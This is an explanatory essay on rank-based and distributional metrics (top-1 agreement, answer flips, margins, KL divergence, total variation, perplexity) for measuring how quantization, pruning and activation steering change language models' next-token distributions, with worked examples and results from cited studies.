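# Rank-based and distributional metrics for judging interventions on language models

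## Next-token probabilities, decoding, and the interventions being judged

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Engineers and researchers often alter a finished model. They quantize it (store its numbers less precisely) to make it cheaper to run, prune it to make it smaller, or steer it by adding something to its internal activity while it runs. Each intervention changes the probabilities, and anyone who wants to use the altered model needs a way to measure how much.

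Rank-based metrics compare the order of the candidate tokens before and after an intervention, especially which one comes first, while distributional metrics compare the tokens' probabilities. The two often agree, but they disagree when an intervention moves a lot of probability without changing the order, or moves only a little and changes it. In those cases, the choice of metric can decide whether the intervention looks harmless.

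### From context to probabilities

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens a model can produce, typically has tens of thousands of entries. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the calculation. The network compresses the context (all the text so far) into a single list of numbers, the hidden vector h, with somewhere between a thousand and ten thousand entries. Every token v in the vocabulary has a vector u_v of the same length. The inner product of h and u_v is that token's score:

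z_v = ⟨h, u_v⟩

These raw scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function makes them so, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Suppose the vocabulary had only five tokens, A to E, with logits 3.91, 3.40, 2.71, 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are about 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1, which add up to 100. Dividing each by this total gives the next-token distribution P = (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04, 0.01). P is the running example from here on.

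The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all five logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the normalization, so an intervention that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For example, A's logit is 0.51 higher than B's, which is ln(0.50/0.30).

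### From probabilities to text

The network outputs the whole next-token distribution. To generate text, the software around the model picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The rule it uses to pick the token is called the decoding rule.

Greedy decoding always takes the top-1 token, meaning the most probable one. From P it always picks A, and the other four probabilities have no effect as long as A stays ahead. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes greedy decoding as still widely used despite known weaknesses. Taking the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text overall, and the output tends to be repetitive.

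Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In the example, the probabilities divide a line of length 1 into pieces of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the token whose piece it lands in, so 0.62 gives B. Sampling from the unmodified distribution causes problems because a real vocabulary has a long tail of implausible tokens. If these tokens jointly hold 3% of the probability, as in Aboulalaâ's example, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and the model will generate all later tokens from a context that includes the mistake.

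So practitioners usually adjust the distribution before sampling from it. Temperature is a positive number T that divides all the logits before the softmax. Values above one flatten the distribution and values below one sharpen it, so T = 0.5 turns P into roughly (0.686, 0.247, 0.062, 0.004, 0.000). Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so k = 2 leaves A with 0.625 and B with 0.375. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales them in the same way. With p = 0.9, it keeps A, B and C, whose probabilities sum to 0.95, and rescales them to 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158.

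The size of the top-p set varies by position and also depends on the temperature, which is conventionally applied before top-p truncation. At T = 2, the three most likely tokens of P have a combined probability of only about 0.85, so the top-p set also includes D. The top-k set stays the same.

Users often have little say in which decoding rule applies. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) notes that most open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) come with recommended sampling settings, such as a temperature of 0.7 and a top-k of 20 for Qwen3. Whoever runs such a model can override them, but providers of hosted models are starting to restrict these settings. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page lists a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, and warns that the service ignores any other values. Google's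 later guide, *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, tells developers to remove the three parameters from their code. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company dropped the same three from the message methods of its Python library in August 2026. A developer who uses Gemini 3.6 Flash therefore gets sampled text even if greedy decoding would suit the task better, which matters when a study reports only what happened to the top-1 token.

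Greedy decoding is also less repeatable than its definition suggests. Computers store logits at limited precision, so two tokens can tie for first place. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found exact ties in 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention backend, the software routine that carries out one part of the network's arithmetic, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts. Some of the difference between an altered model and its original may therefore have nothing to do with the alteration, and a careful study would first measure how much the output varies without it.

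### What the interventions change

In every comparison the unmodified model serves as the reference model.

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. The weights, the learned numbers that define the model, usually take 16 bits each. At 4 bits, the software rounds each weight to one of 16 values on a grid. Helcig and colleagues give the example of weights between −0.8 and 1.2. A 16-value grid over exactly that range has steps of 0.133. A grid symmetric about zero must run from −1.2 to 1.2, with steps of 0.16, which raises the variance of the rounding error by 44%. The errors pass from layer to layer until they reach the logits. Some methods also quantize the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each input, or the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. Activations are harder to round than weights because they vary with the input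 and the token, as *PhaseQuant* (2026) explains. The shorthand W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

Pruning removes parts of the network. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero. Wanda also takes into account how large the inputs to each weight tend to be. Other methods remove whole structures. SliceGPT deletes a fraction of the rows and columns of the weight matrices, and layer dropping deletes entire layers, often the last few. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested Wanda, SliceGPT and layer dropping alongside several kinds of quantization.

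Activation steering adds a vector s, multiplied by a strength α, to a model's hidden states (the vectors passed between layers) while the model runs, leaving its weights unchanged. A common way to get s is to average the activations over prompts that show some trait and subtract the average over prompts that do not. If αs were added directly to the final vector h, token v's logit would change by exactly α⟨s, u_v⟩. This amount differs from token to token, so steering can reorder the candidates. In practice, researchers usually intervene at earlier layers, and the later layers transform the addition in ways that no such simple formula captures. Wang and colleagues describe several variants, including Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts the activations of a limited number of attention heads (small units within a layer) to make answers more truthful.

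Researchers use ablation to find out what a component contributes. They replace the output of an attention head or a layer with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and observe how the logits change. A related technique removes a single direction from the hidden states by replacing each hidden state h with h − ⟨h, r⟩r, where r is a unit vector in that direction.

How to read a metric depends on the purpose of the intervention. A changed distribution is a side effect of quantization that should be kept small, but steering is meant to change the distribution, so a distance near zero probably means that the steering failed.

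### Fidelity and capability

Fidelity is closeness to the reference model, and capability is performance on a task. Dutta and colleagues make a similar division between distance metrics and capability metrics. Their distance metrics are KL divergence and the share of test answers that switch between correct and incorrect. They class accuracy and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts a given text) as capability metrics. They argue that distance is the better test of a compressed model because the model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for the original.

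That argument is strongest for an organisation that has already tested the original model and wants its findings to apply to the modified one. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone might be enough for someone with one narrow task and a good benchmark for it.

Fidelity is the stricter standard. Helcig and colleagues call a quantized model task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within the variation that random sampling produces, and distribution-lossless if its next-token distribution is practically indistinguishable from the original's. Their method needed as few as 3.3 bits per weight for task-lossless quantization, depending on the model, and 5 to 6 for distribution-lossless quantization.

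Equal losses of fidelity can also have different effects on capability. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that were equally far from the original in KL divergence and had nearly the same share of changed top-1 tokens. The copy made by magnitude pruning lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the copy made with Wanda gained 4.8.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

Under teacher forcing, the researcher compares two models on a text fixed in advance, so both have the same preceding tokens at every position. Felicio did this for 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. Most of the text was answers the reference model wrote by greedy decoding, and the rest was existing prose. Each altered copy then computed its next-token distribution at every position of that text. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the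 same method to amino acids instead of words, giving both the original and the 4-bit model the correct protein sequence as input.

In free generation, each model continues from its own output. Once the two texts differ by a single token, the models have different contexts at every later position, so comparing them position by position no longer makes sense.

A token flip is a position where the two models' top-1 tokens differ. If the fixed text is the reference model's own greedy output, the altered model's free greedy text will match it exactly up to the first token flip and differ there. If 2% of positions flipped independently, a 100-token answer would come out unchanged only about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). This estimate is rough because real flips cluster, as Felicio found. It also does not show whether the new text is any worse, because two different derivations can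 reach the same result.

Free generation is closer to what users get, but its results also depend on settings that can have a larger effect than the intervention. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark and varied only the maximum length of the answer. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. In another test, Verma kept the generated text fixed and changed only the rule for finding the final answer, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Quantization often shifts accuracy by a point or two, which is too small to detect by comparing two studies with different settings.

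Multiple-choice tests avoid most of this. On MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects, scoring requires only one token, the letter of the answer. Dutta and colleagues warn that accuracy on that token may be a poor proxy for the model's performance when it writes at length.

### Two changes to one distribution

The running example uses small numbers to show how the two kinds of metric differ. It alters P in two ways.

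| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference P | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Change 1 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.199 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| Change 2 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Change 1 sets the temperature to 2. All five probabilities change, but their order stays the same because dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot reorder them. *TempQuant* (2026) uses this kind of change in practice, fitting temperatures to quantized models to bring their distributions closer to those of the original models. In Change 2, only the probabilities of A and B change, and A and B swap places in the order.

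A rank-based metric detects Change 2 but not Change 1. KL divergence and total variation, the main distributional metrics, detect both changes and are larger for Change 1. Under greedy decoding, the rank-based metric is correct, at least for this one token, because Change 1 still yields A and Change 2 yields B. Under sampling, A comes up 50% of the time in the reference, 36% after Change 1 and 39% after Change 2, so Change 1 reduces A's probability slightly more even though it preserves every rank. Change 1 also raises the combined probability of D and E from 5% to about 15%, while Change 2 leaves both unchanged.

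How much these changes matter depends on what the tokens are. A and B might be synonyms, or one might begin an answer and the other a refusal. It also depends on whether anyone uses the probabilities directly, for instance to measure the model's confidence. We therefore need to know when a metric that reports only Change 2 is good enough, and when leaving out Change 1 hides something a user would notice.

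## Top-1 agreement, answer flips, ranks and margins

In the literature on compressed models, "flip" can mean either a change in the top-ranked token or a change in whether a test answer is correct. Different wordings can reach the same answer, so the number of flips of one kind is weak evidence of the number of the other.

### What each measure counts

Task accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, measures capability. The remaining measures compare an altered model with its reference model.

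Top-1 agreement is the share of token positions where the two models give the highest probability to the same token, usually under teacher forcing. It needs no answer key and works on any text. Some systems depend on it directly. Felicio mentions caches that store outputs for reuse and regression tests that compare a new version of a model with an old one.

Answer flips are questions whose answer changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. A question that both models get wrong does not count, even if their wrong answers differ. Dutta and colleagues leave these cases out partly because two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong text when they write freely, so counting them would inflate the number of flips. The omission matters more on multiple-choice tests, where including these cases would raise their flip counts by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense text completion, and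 by 43% on MMLU.

Top-k overlap is the share of the reference model's k highest-ranked tokens that are also in the altered model's top k. In Change 2 from the running example, where A and B swap places, the top-1 tokens differ but the top-2 overlap is complete. The measure can be too insensitive to be useful. When Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, edited the internal memory of a small language model, even random edits left top-k overlap at about 0.995 on average. Top-k overlap could not distinguish random edits from carefully chosen ones, although KL divergence could.

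Rank correlation compares the two complete orderings. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places a token moved and n is the number of tokens. In Change 2 two tokens move one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the same swap would leave ρ within about one part in ten trillion of 1. Swapping D and E instead of A and B gives exactly the same value, even though greedy decoding would pick neither. Over a whole vocabulary, rank correlation is therefore mostly a measure of what happened to tokens the model will almost never produce.

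A researcher can track the rank of one token chosen in advance, such as the correct answer or a word that steering is meant to promote. In Change 2, the rank of B goes from 2 to 1.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose a reference model and its quantized copy answer the same 100 questions.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Reference wrong | 8 | 22 | 30 |
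| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Both models score 70%. The copy lost eight correct answers and gained eight others, so 16% of the answers flipped. If it also swapped one wrong option for another on five of the 22 questions that both got wrong, 21 answers changed in all.

Dutta and colleagues introduced answer flips as a metric in 2024 after finding this pattern in the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) and Yi (6 and 34 billion). They applied six quantization schemes and tested the quantized models on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, had negligible flips. When they dropped layers from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the number of flips on MMLU rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, while accuracy hardly changed. Across the compressed models, flips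 also correlated with KL divergence, with a Spearman correlation of 0.981 on MMLU.

The pattern is general. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from published question-by-question results, covering models from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median share of answers that flipped was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons the two accuracies were identical, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right.

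When models that judge other models' output are quantized, their new errors and new correct decisions can cancel almost exactly. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized eight reward models, which give a response a numerical score, and three chat models acting as judges, which pick the better of two responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. Plain rounding to 4 bits changed 6.37% of the decisions of one judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but moved its accuracy by only 0.07 points, because it got 94 pairs newly wrong and 96 newly right. Under NF4, a common 4-bit format, a reward model with one billion parameters got 60 pairs newly wrong and 59 newly right.

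In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure, correctness agreement (CA), which is the share of questions that both models answer correctly. In the table above it is 62%. They prove that if both models have accuracy α, CA can range from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. Two models that each score 60% could therefore share anywhere from a third to all of their correct answers.

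CA needs careful reading because it depends on accuracy as well as on agreement. Two identical models that score 40% have a CA of 40%. The share of answer flips follows from CA and the two accuracies:

answer flips = Acc₀ + Acc_q − 2·CA

In the table this gives 0.70 + 0.70 − 1.24 = 0.16. Rababah and colleagues instead treat one minus CA as the flip rate, which also counts every question that both models got wrong. Their best CA, 0.682 for a 6-bit Mistral-7B on the science questions of ARC, then gives a flip rate of 31.8%. The calculation used for the table gives about 15%, based on the accuracies they list for the two models, 0.808 and 0.710.

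Even 15% may be too high. Their Llama-3.1-8B falls from 0.811 to 0.642 on ARC when quantized to 8 bits, then barely changes down to 3 bits. Dutta and colleagues saw no such drop at 8 bits, and a drop caused by rounding should grow as the number of bits falls. I suspect something besides the weights differed between the base and quantized runs.

The exception in their tests was SmoothQuant, an 8-bit scheme that also rounds activations. It changed more than a third of Yi-34B's correct MMLU answers. Q8_0, the 8-bit format that Rababah and colleagues used, has done much better elsewhere. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), it lowered accuracy over 31,275 questions by less than 0.1 points in each of two models.

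Blagojevich and Sunderland studied Clef-flash and Clef, Cloudflare models with 9 and 27 billion parameters that choose one option from a fixed list in a single step. A 4-bit version of Clef gave only six fewer correct answers than the original, but it changed 1,000 decisions. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another.

### Why answers flip

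A margin is the gap between the top two options. In P, A leads B by 0.20 in probability and by 0.51 in log-probability. An intervention will put B ahead of A only if it raises B's logit relative to A's by more than 0.51.

Margins explain why gains and losses nearly cancel. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers have smaller margins than correct ones. On MMLU, the average gap in probability between Llama-2-70B's two best options was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. This difference largely offsets the fact that any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer on a four-option test can move to three other options, only one of which is right.

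Suppose a model with those rates starts with 60 of 100 questions right. It loses 3.0 correct answers and changes 5.3 wrong ones. If a third of those 5.3 become right, it gains 1.8, so accuracy falls by 1.2 points while 4.8 answers flip between right and wrong. The share that become right is usually somewhat higher than a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely, so accuracy falls even less.

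Shewale and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. For a reward model, the margin m is the difference between the scores of two responses. For a judge, it is the difference between the logits of the two verdict tokens. They treat quantization as adding a random error to m, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A decision flips when the error points against the margin and exceeds it, so

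P(flip | m) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An exact tie flips half the time. A margin of one σ flips about 16% of the time, two σ about 2.3% and three σ about 0.1%. The value of σ comes from comparing the two models' margins directly, so nobody has to fit the formula to observed flips.

They tested it on 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer, estimating σ on half of the RewardBench pairs and predicting the flip rate on the other half. The prediction was too high in all 30. For an 8-billion-parameter model under NF4, the predicted rate was 2.13% and the observed rate was 1.21%. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the rates were 11.76% and 7.47%. They do not explain the excess. The formula was better at predicting where flips happen, since at least 89% of the flips in every setting had margins below two σ.

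The formula was less reliable for the judges, predicting too few flips in two of six settings. One miss was small (4.34% predicted, 4.79% observed), but for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under plain 4-bit rounding, the formula predicted 23.58% and the observed rate was 37.55%. That judge changed decisions at margins of three to five σ, where normally distributed noise would almost never cause a flip. The formula should therefore be used as an upper limit on flips only for reward models.

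The formula is also less accurate than counting flips on a sample from the same benchmark. The flip rate on 200 sample problems predicted the rate on the rest of RewardBench to within 0.99 points on average, compared with 2.35 for the formula. But the formula was more accurate when both estimates were carried over from RewardBench to a set of deliberately misleading mathematics solutions. It was off by 0.59 points and the measured rate by 3.40, because a measured rate only holds for data with a similar mix of margins.

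Another explanation is that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Blagojevich and Sunderland credit it to Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, who used the fitted shrinkage to predict flip rates in 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Shrinkage alone, like a higher temperature, cannot flip a decision, so flips also require noise or a constant offset. Shewale and colleagues saw margins shrink, but adding shrinkage and an offset to their formula improved its predictions in only 17 of the 30 settings. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter decision model, and found an offset rather than shrinkage. The evidence that decisions with small margins flip is much firmer than the evidence for any particular mechanism.

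Margins can also narrow without any answer flipping. *HiFA4* (2026) examined a method that quantizes a model's attention calculations to 4 bits. Direct quantization reduced the gap between the top two logits even on questions that every version of the model answered correctly. Accuracy and flip counts would not show this, but a smaller change in the logits would now be enough to flip those answers.

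### Flip rates depend on the questions

If small margins cause flips, flips should cluster where the reference model spreads its probability across several options. For Clef-flash, the top option had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the test questions. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, these questions accounted for every flip from the Q8_0 version and 86% of the flips from NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. NVFP4 changed the answers to only 11 of the 18,125 questions where the reference gave its top option a probability of at least 0.9.

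A flip rate depends on the questions as well as the model. Khan and Tiwari found that one kind of 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of Laya's decisions on data resembling its training set and 21.4% on public benchmark questions, where its accuracy was near chance. Dutta and colleagues likewise found fewer flips on easier tasks. Their 4-bit models flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU and 3 to 6% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

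Difficulty predicts flip rates only roughly, though. In Singh's collection, the median flip rate was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder test, although the two figures may come from different models.

The number of options also affects how often the top choice changes. Shewale and colleagues had the one-billion-parameter reward model with the 60 losses and 59 gains choose the best of 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The original and the NF4 version chose different candidates on 50.3% of the problems, or 34.5% without exact ties for the best score. With 64 candidates, the top two scores are likely to be close, so a small error can swap them. The final answers differed on only 4.5% of the problems, because most swaps were between solutions that reached the same result.

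### Answers that change without an intervention

Some answers change even when nobody alters the model. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how many by running both Clef models on the same 2,400 decisions under different conditions. They restarted the server with identical settings, switched the serving engine (the software that runs the model), changed the batch size (the number of requests processed together) and swapped a kernel (the low-level routine for one part of the calculation).

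| What changed | Flips, Clef-flash (9B) | Flips, Clef (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp engine, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM engine, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM engine, 8-bit FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM engine, 4-bit NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization, Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
| 8-bit quantization, FP8 | 51 | 39 |
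| 4-bit quantization, Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
| 4-bit quantization, NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

Here a flip is any change in the top option, including a change from one wrong option to another. The 4-bit effects are much larger than those of anything other than quantization. The 8-bit effects are harder to interpret. Q8_0 changed 21 of Clef-flash's decisions, about as many as a restart of the NVFP4 version did. But Q8_0 runs on llama.cpp, which reproduced its 16-bit results exactly after a restart, so quantization probably caused the 21 flips.

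A single repeat may not be enough to establish the noise floor. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's NVFP4 version a third time, it differed from the second run on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. The effects of quantization and of switching engines also aren't additive. FP8 quantization changed 51 of Clef-flash's decisions within one engine, but quantizing and switching engines together changed only 47. A study that runs the original on one engine and the quantized copy on another therefore doesn't properly measure either effect.

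These numbers are small because each decision takes one step. Longer outputs give small differences more chances to change the result, as Verma's test of attention backends showed. By contrast, when Khan and Tiwari reran Laya with different batch sizes and a different question order, none of its 2,294 decisions changed.

Flips also determine how many questions a test needs. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between two models' scores, so the variance of that difference depends on how often answers flip. Singh gives the number of questions needed to show that two models' accuracies are within a tolerance t of each other:

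n = 6.18 · p / t²

Here p is the share of answer flips. The constant corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and an 80% chance of declaring them equivalent if their true accuracies are equal. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K problems, one made with GPTQ and the other with AWQ. Both methods tune their rounding on sample text. The two versions scored 0.58 points apart, but 17.66% of the answers flipped, so showing equivalence within two points would require 2,730 problems. In five of eight such comparisons, drawing a different sample of tuning text reversed the order of the two methods. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with a tolerance stated in advance.

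### What ranks leave out

A very small change in probability can change a token's rank. Suppose A has a probability of 0.401 and B 0.399, with the remaining 0.200 spread over other tokens. Raising B's logit by 0.01 gives B about 0.4014 and A about 0.3994. B has gained only about a quarter of a percentage point, but it is now the top-1 token, so greedy decoding produces B instead of A. Detecting the change by sampling from the model would take many thousands of draws.

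Conversely, a large change in rank can have no effect on the text. Young used Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which some layers store information from earlier tokens in a matrix and use it to process later ones. He calculated which addition to this matrix should raise the logit of a chosen target token. He wrote this addition into three consecutive positions at three times the size of the model's own entries, then let the model generate 20 tokens greedily.

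When the unmodified model ranked the target between 100th and 1,000th, the target appeared in all 300 continuations with the edit and in a third without it, although the 300 trials came from only 30 prompts. Three other groups of tokens did not fit the context and started at about rank 17,000 or lower. The edit moved them by a median of 4,039 to 17,526 places, depending on the group, but none appeared in any continuation.

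The probabilities make this less surprising. Across all four groups, the median increase in the target's log-probability at the first step was 1.27 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 3.6. An increase of that size would leave a token that started at one in ten million still below one in two million. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, most of them extremely unlikely at any position, so a token can overtake thousands of others and still be far from first place. If Young had reported only the change in rank, the edits with no visible effect would have looked far stronger than the ones that worked, which moved their targets by a median of 517 places.

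## KL divergence and total variation

Unlike ranks, divergences depend on how much the probabilities have changed. A divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The three common ones in work on language models are total variation, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence. Below, P is the reference model's next-token distribution and Q is the altered model's.

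### Definitions

Total variation adds up the absolute differences in probability and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_v |P(v) − Q(v)|

The half is there because any probability one token loses goes to another, so the sum counts it twice. In Change 2, A loses 0.11 and B gains 0.11, so the total variation is 0.11. In Change 1, A and B together lose 0.154, and C, D and E gain it. Total variation is at most one, and it reaches one only if no token is possible under both distributions.

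Total variation is also the largest amount by which the probability of any set of tokens has changed. Suppose a refusal can begin with any of 20 tokens. If total variation at the position where the refusal would begin is 0.05, the combined probability of those 20 tokens has changed by at most 5 percentage points.

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by P:

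KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v))

In Change 2, A contributes 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.39) = 0.124 and B contributes 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.41) = −0.094. The other three tokens contribute nothing, so the KL divergence is 0.0305 nats. KL divergence is never negative, although individual terms such as B's can be.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

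Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite because M, the average of P and Q, gives some probability to every token that is possible under either. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (1 bit with base-2 logarithms). *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg et al., 2026) uses total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence for quantized models because both are bounded and symmetric, whereas a few improbable tokens can dominate KL.

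| | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 token | A, as before | B instead of A |
| Total variation | 0.154 | 0.110 |
| KL(P ‖ Q), nats | 0.0802 | 0.0305 |
| KL(Q ‖ P), nats | 0.1056 | 0.0312 |
| Jensen-Shannon, nats | 0.0221 | 0.0077 |

On every divergence, the change that preserves all the ranks is the larger one.

Divergences don't depend on what the tokens mean. Qamar and colleagues prove that merging tokens into groups cannot increase total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence. If A and B are synonyms, merging them makes Change 2 disappear, because their combined probability is 0.80 before and after. Change 1 keeps its full 0.154 because A and B both lost probability. Total variation over the whole vocabulary is therefore an upper limit on how much the probabilities of the possible meanings changed.

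In Qamar and colleagues' results, a larger total variation did not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. In the 4-bit format Q4_0, Teuken-7B had a total variation of 0.560 on PIQA, but its accuracy only fell from 68.9% to 68.7%. Mistral-7B in the same format had a total variation of 0.030, and its accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.9%. They measured total variation at a single position, straight after the prompt, but computed accuracy from the likelihoods of the complete answer options. Much of the 56% of probability that shifted in Teuken may have moved between opening tokens that have little to do with which answer is right.

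### Tokens that one model nearly rules out

Suppose an intervention cuts the probability of E from 1% to 0.001% and moves the difference to A. Total variation is 0.010, an eleventh of its value for Change 2. But KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.059, almost double its value for Change 2, because the log-ratio for E is 6.9. If the probability of E fell to zero, KL(P ‖ Q) would be infinite and total variation would still be 0.01.

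In the other direction, KL(Q ‖ P) is only 0.010 for the same intervention, because it weights E's log-ratio by the tiny probability E has left. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes KL weighted by the reference distribution as zero-avoiding, meaning it stays low only if the other distribution gives reasonable probability to everything that is likely under the reference. Studies of compressed models generally use this direction. Felicio chose it to measure how compression disturbs the original model's decisions.

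KL(P ‖ Q) is not very sensitive to increases in the probability of implausible tokens. If such a token rises from 0.001% to 1%, the divergence is only about 0.010. Under sampling, this change is arguably worse than losing one unlikely option, which rarely harms a text, because a 1% chance of nonsense at every position will soon spoil it.

Pinsker's inequality connects KL to total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

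Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to about 0.71 times the square root of KL, measured in nats. For Changes 1 and 2 the limits are 0.200 and 0.124, fairly close to the actual values of 0.154 and 0.110. For the intervention on E the limit is 0.172, seventeen times the actual value. When KL is above 2 nats, the limit is useless because it exceeds one, the largest possible total variation. A tiny total variation doesn't limit KL, which can still be infinite. In Felicio's compressed models, average total variation was 0.44 to 0.51 times the average square root of KL, depending on the model and text.

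### Perplexity

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually comes next in a given text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, the altered model's perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ_i ln Q_i(x_i))

where Q_i is its distribution at position i. If the next token in the text is C, Change 2 has no effect on perplexity, because C stays at 0.15. Change 1 even improves it, because C rises to 0.199.

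Gains and losses at different positions can also cancel, because perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as Dutta and colleagues point out. If one token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and another's rises from 0.4 to 0.5, perplexity doesn't change. Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for each token of a Wikipedia corpus, and the changes caused by quantization looked much like symmetric noise. They therefore recommend reporting KL alongside perplexity.

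How much can cancel depends on whether the reference model or a person wrote the text. The logarithm of perplexity estimates the cross-entropy, which *Hacking Generative Perplexity* splits into the entropy of the text's source (how spread out its choices are) and the KL divergence from that source to the model. If the reference model wrote the text by sampling from its unmodified distribution, switching to the altered model raises expected log-perplexity by exactly KL(P ‖ Q). This isn't guaranteed for human text, which the altered model may predict better than the original does. *GLASS* (2025), a paper on running only part of a network for each input, measures perplexity on responses that the full model generated, which makes the metric more like a measure of fidelity to that model.

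KL and the rise in log-perplexity can be close in practice. Helcig and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to several precisions. At about 4 bits per weight, KL was 0.0277 and log-perplexity rose by about 0.030. At 5 bits, the figures were 0.0068 and 0.008. At 7 bits, the change in perplexity rounded to zero, but KL was still higher than at 8 bits (0.0004 versus 0.0001).

### Coupled samplers and the expected acceptance rate

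Imagine two samplers, one drawing tokens from P and the other from Q. Someone may coordinate their random choices in any way that leaves each sampler's own probabilities intact. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a coupling. The two samplers can't both pick token v more often than the smaller of P(v) and Q(v), so the probability that they agree is at most

Σ_v min(P(v), Q(v)) = 1 − TV(P, Q)

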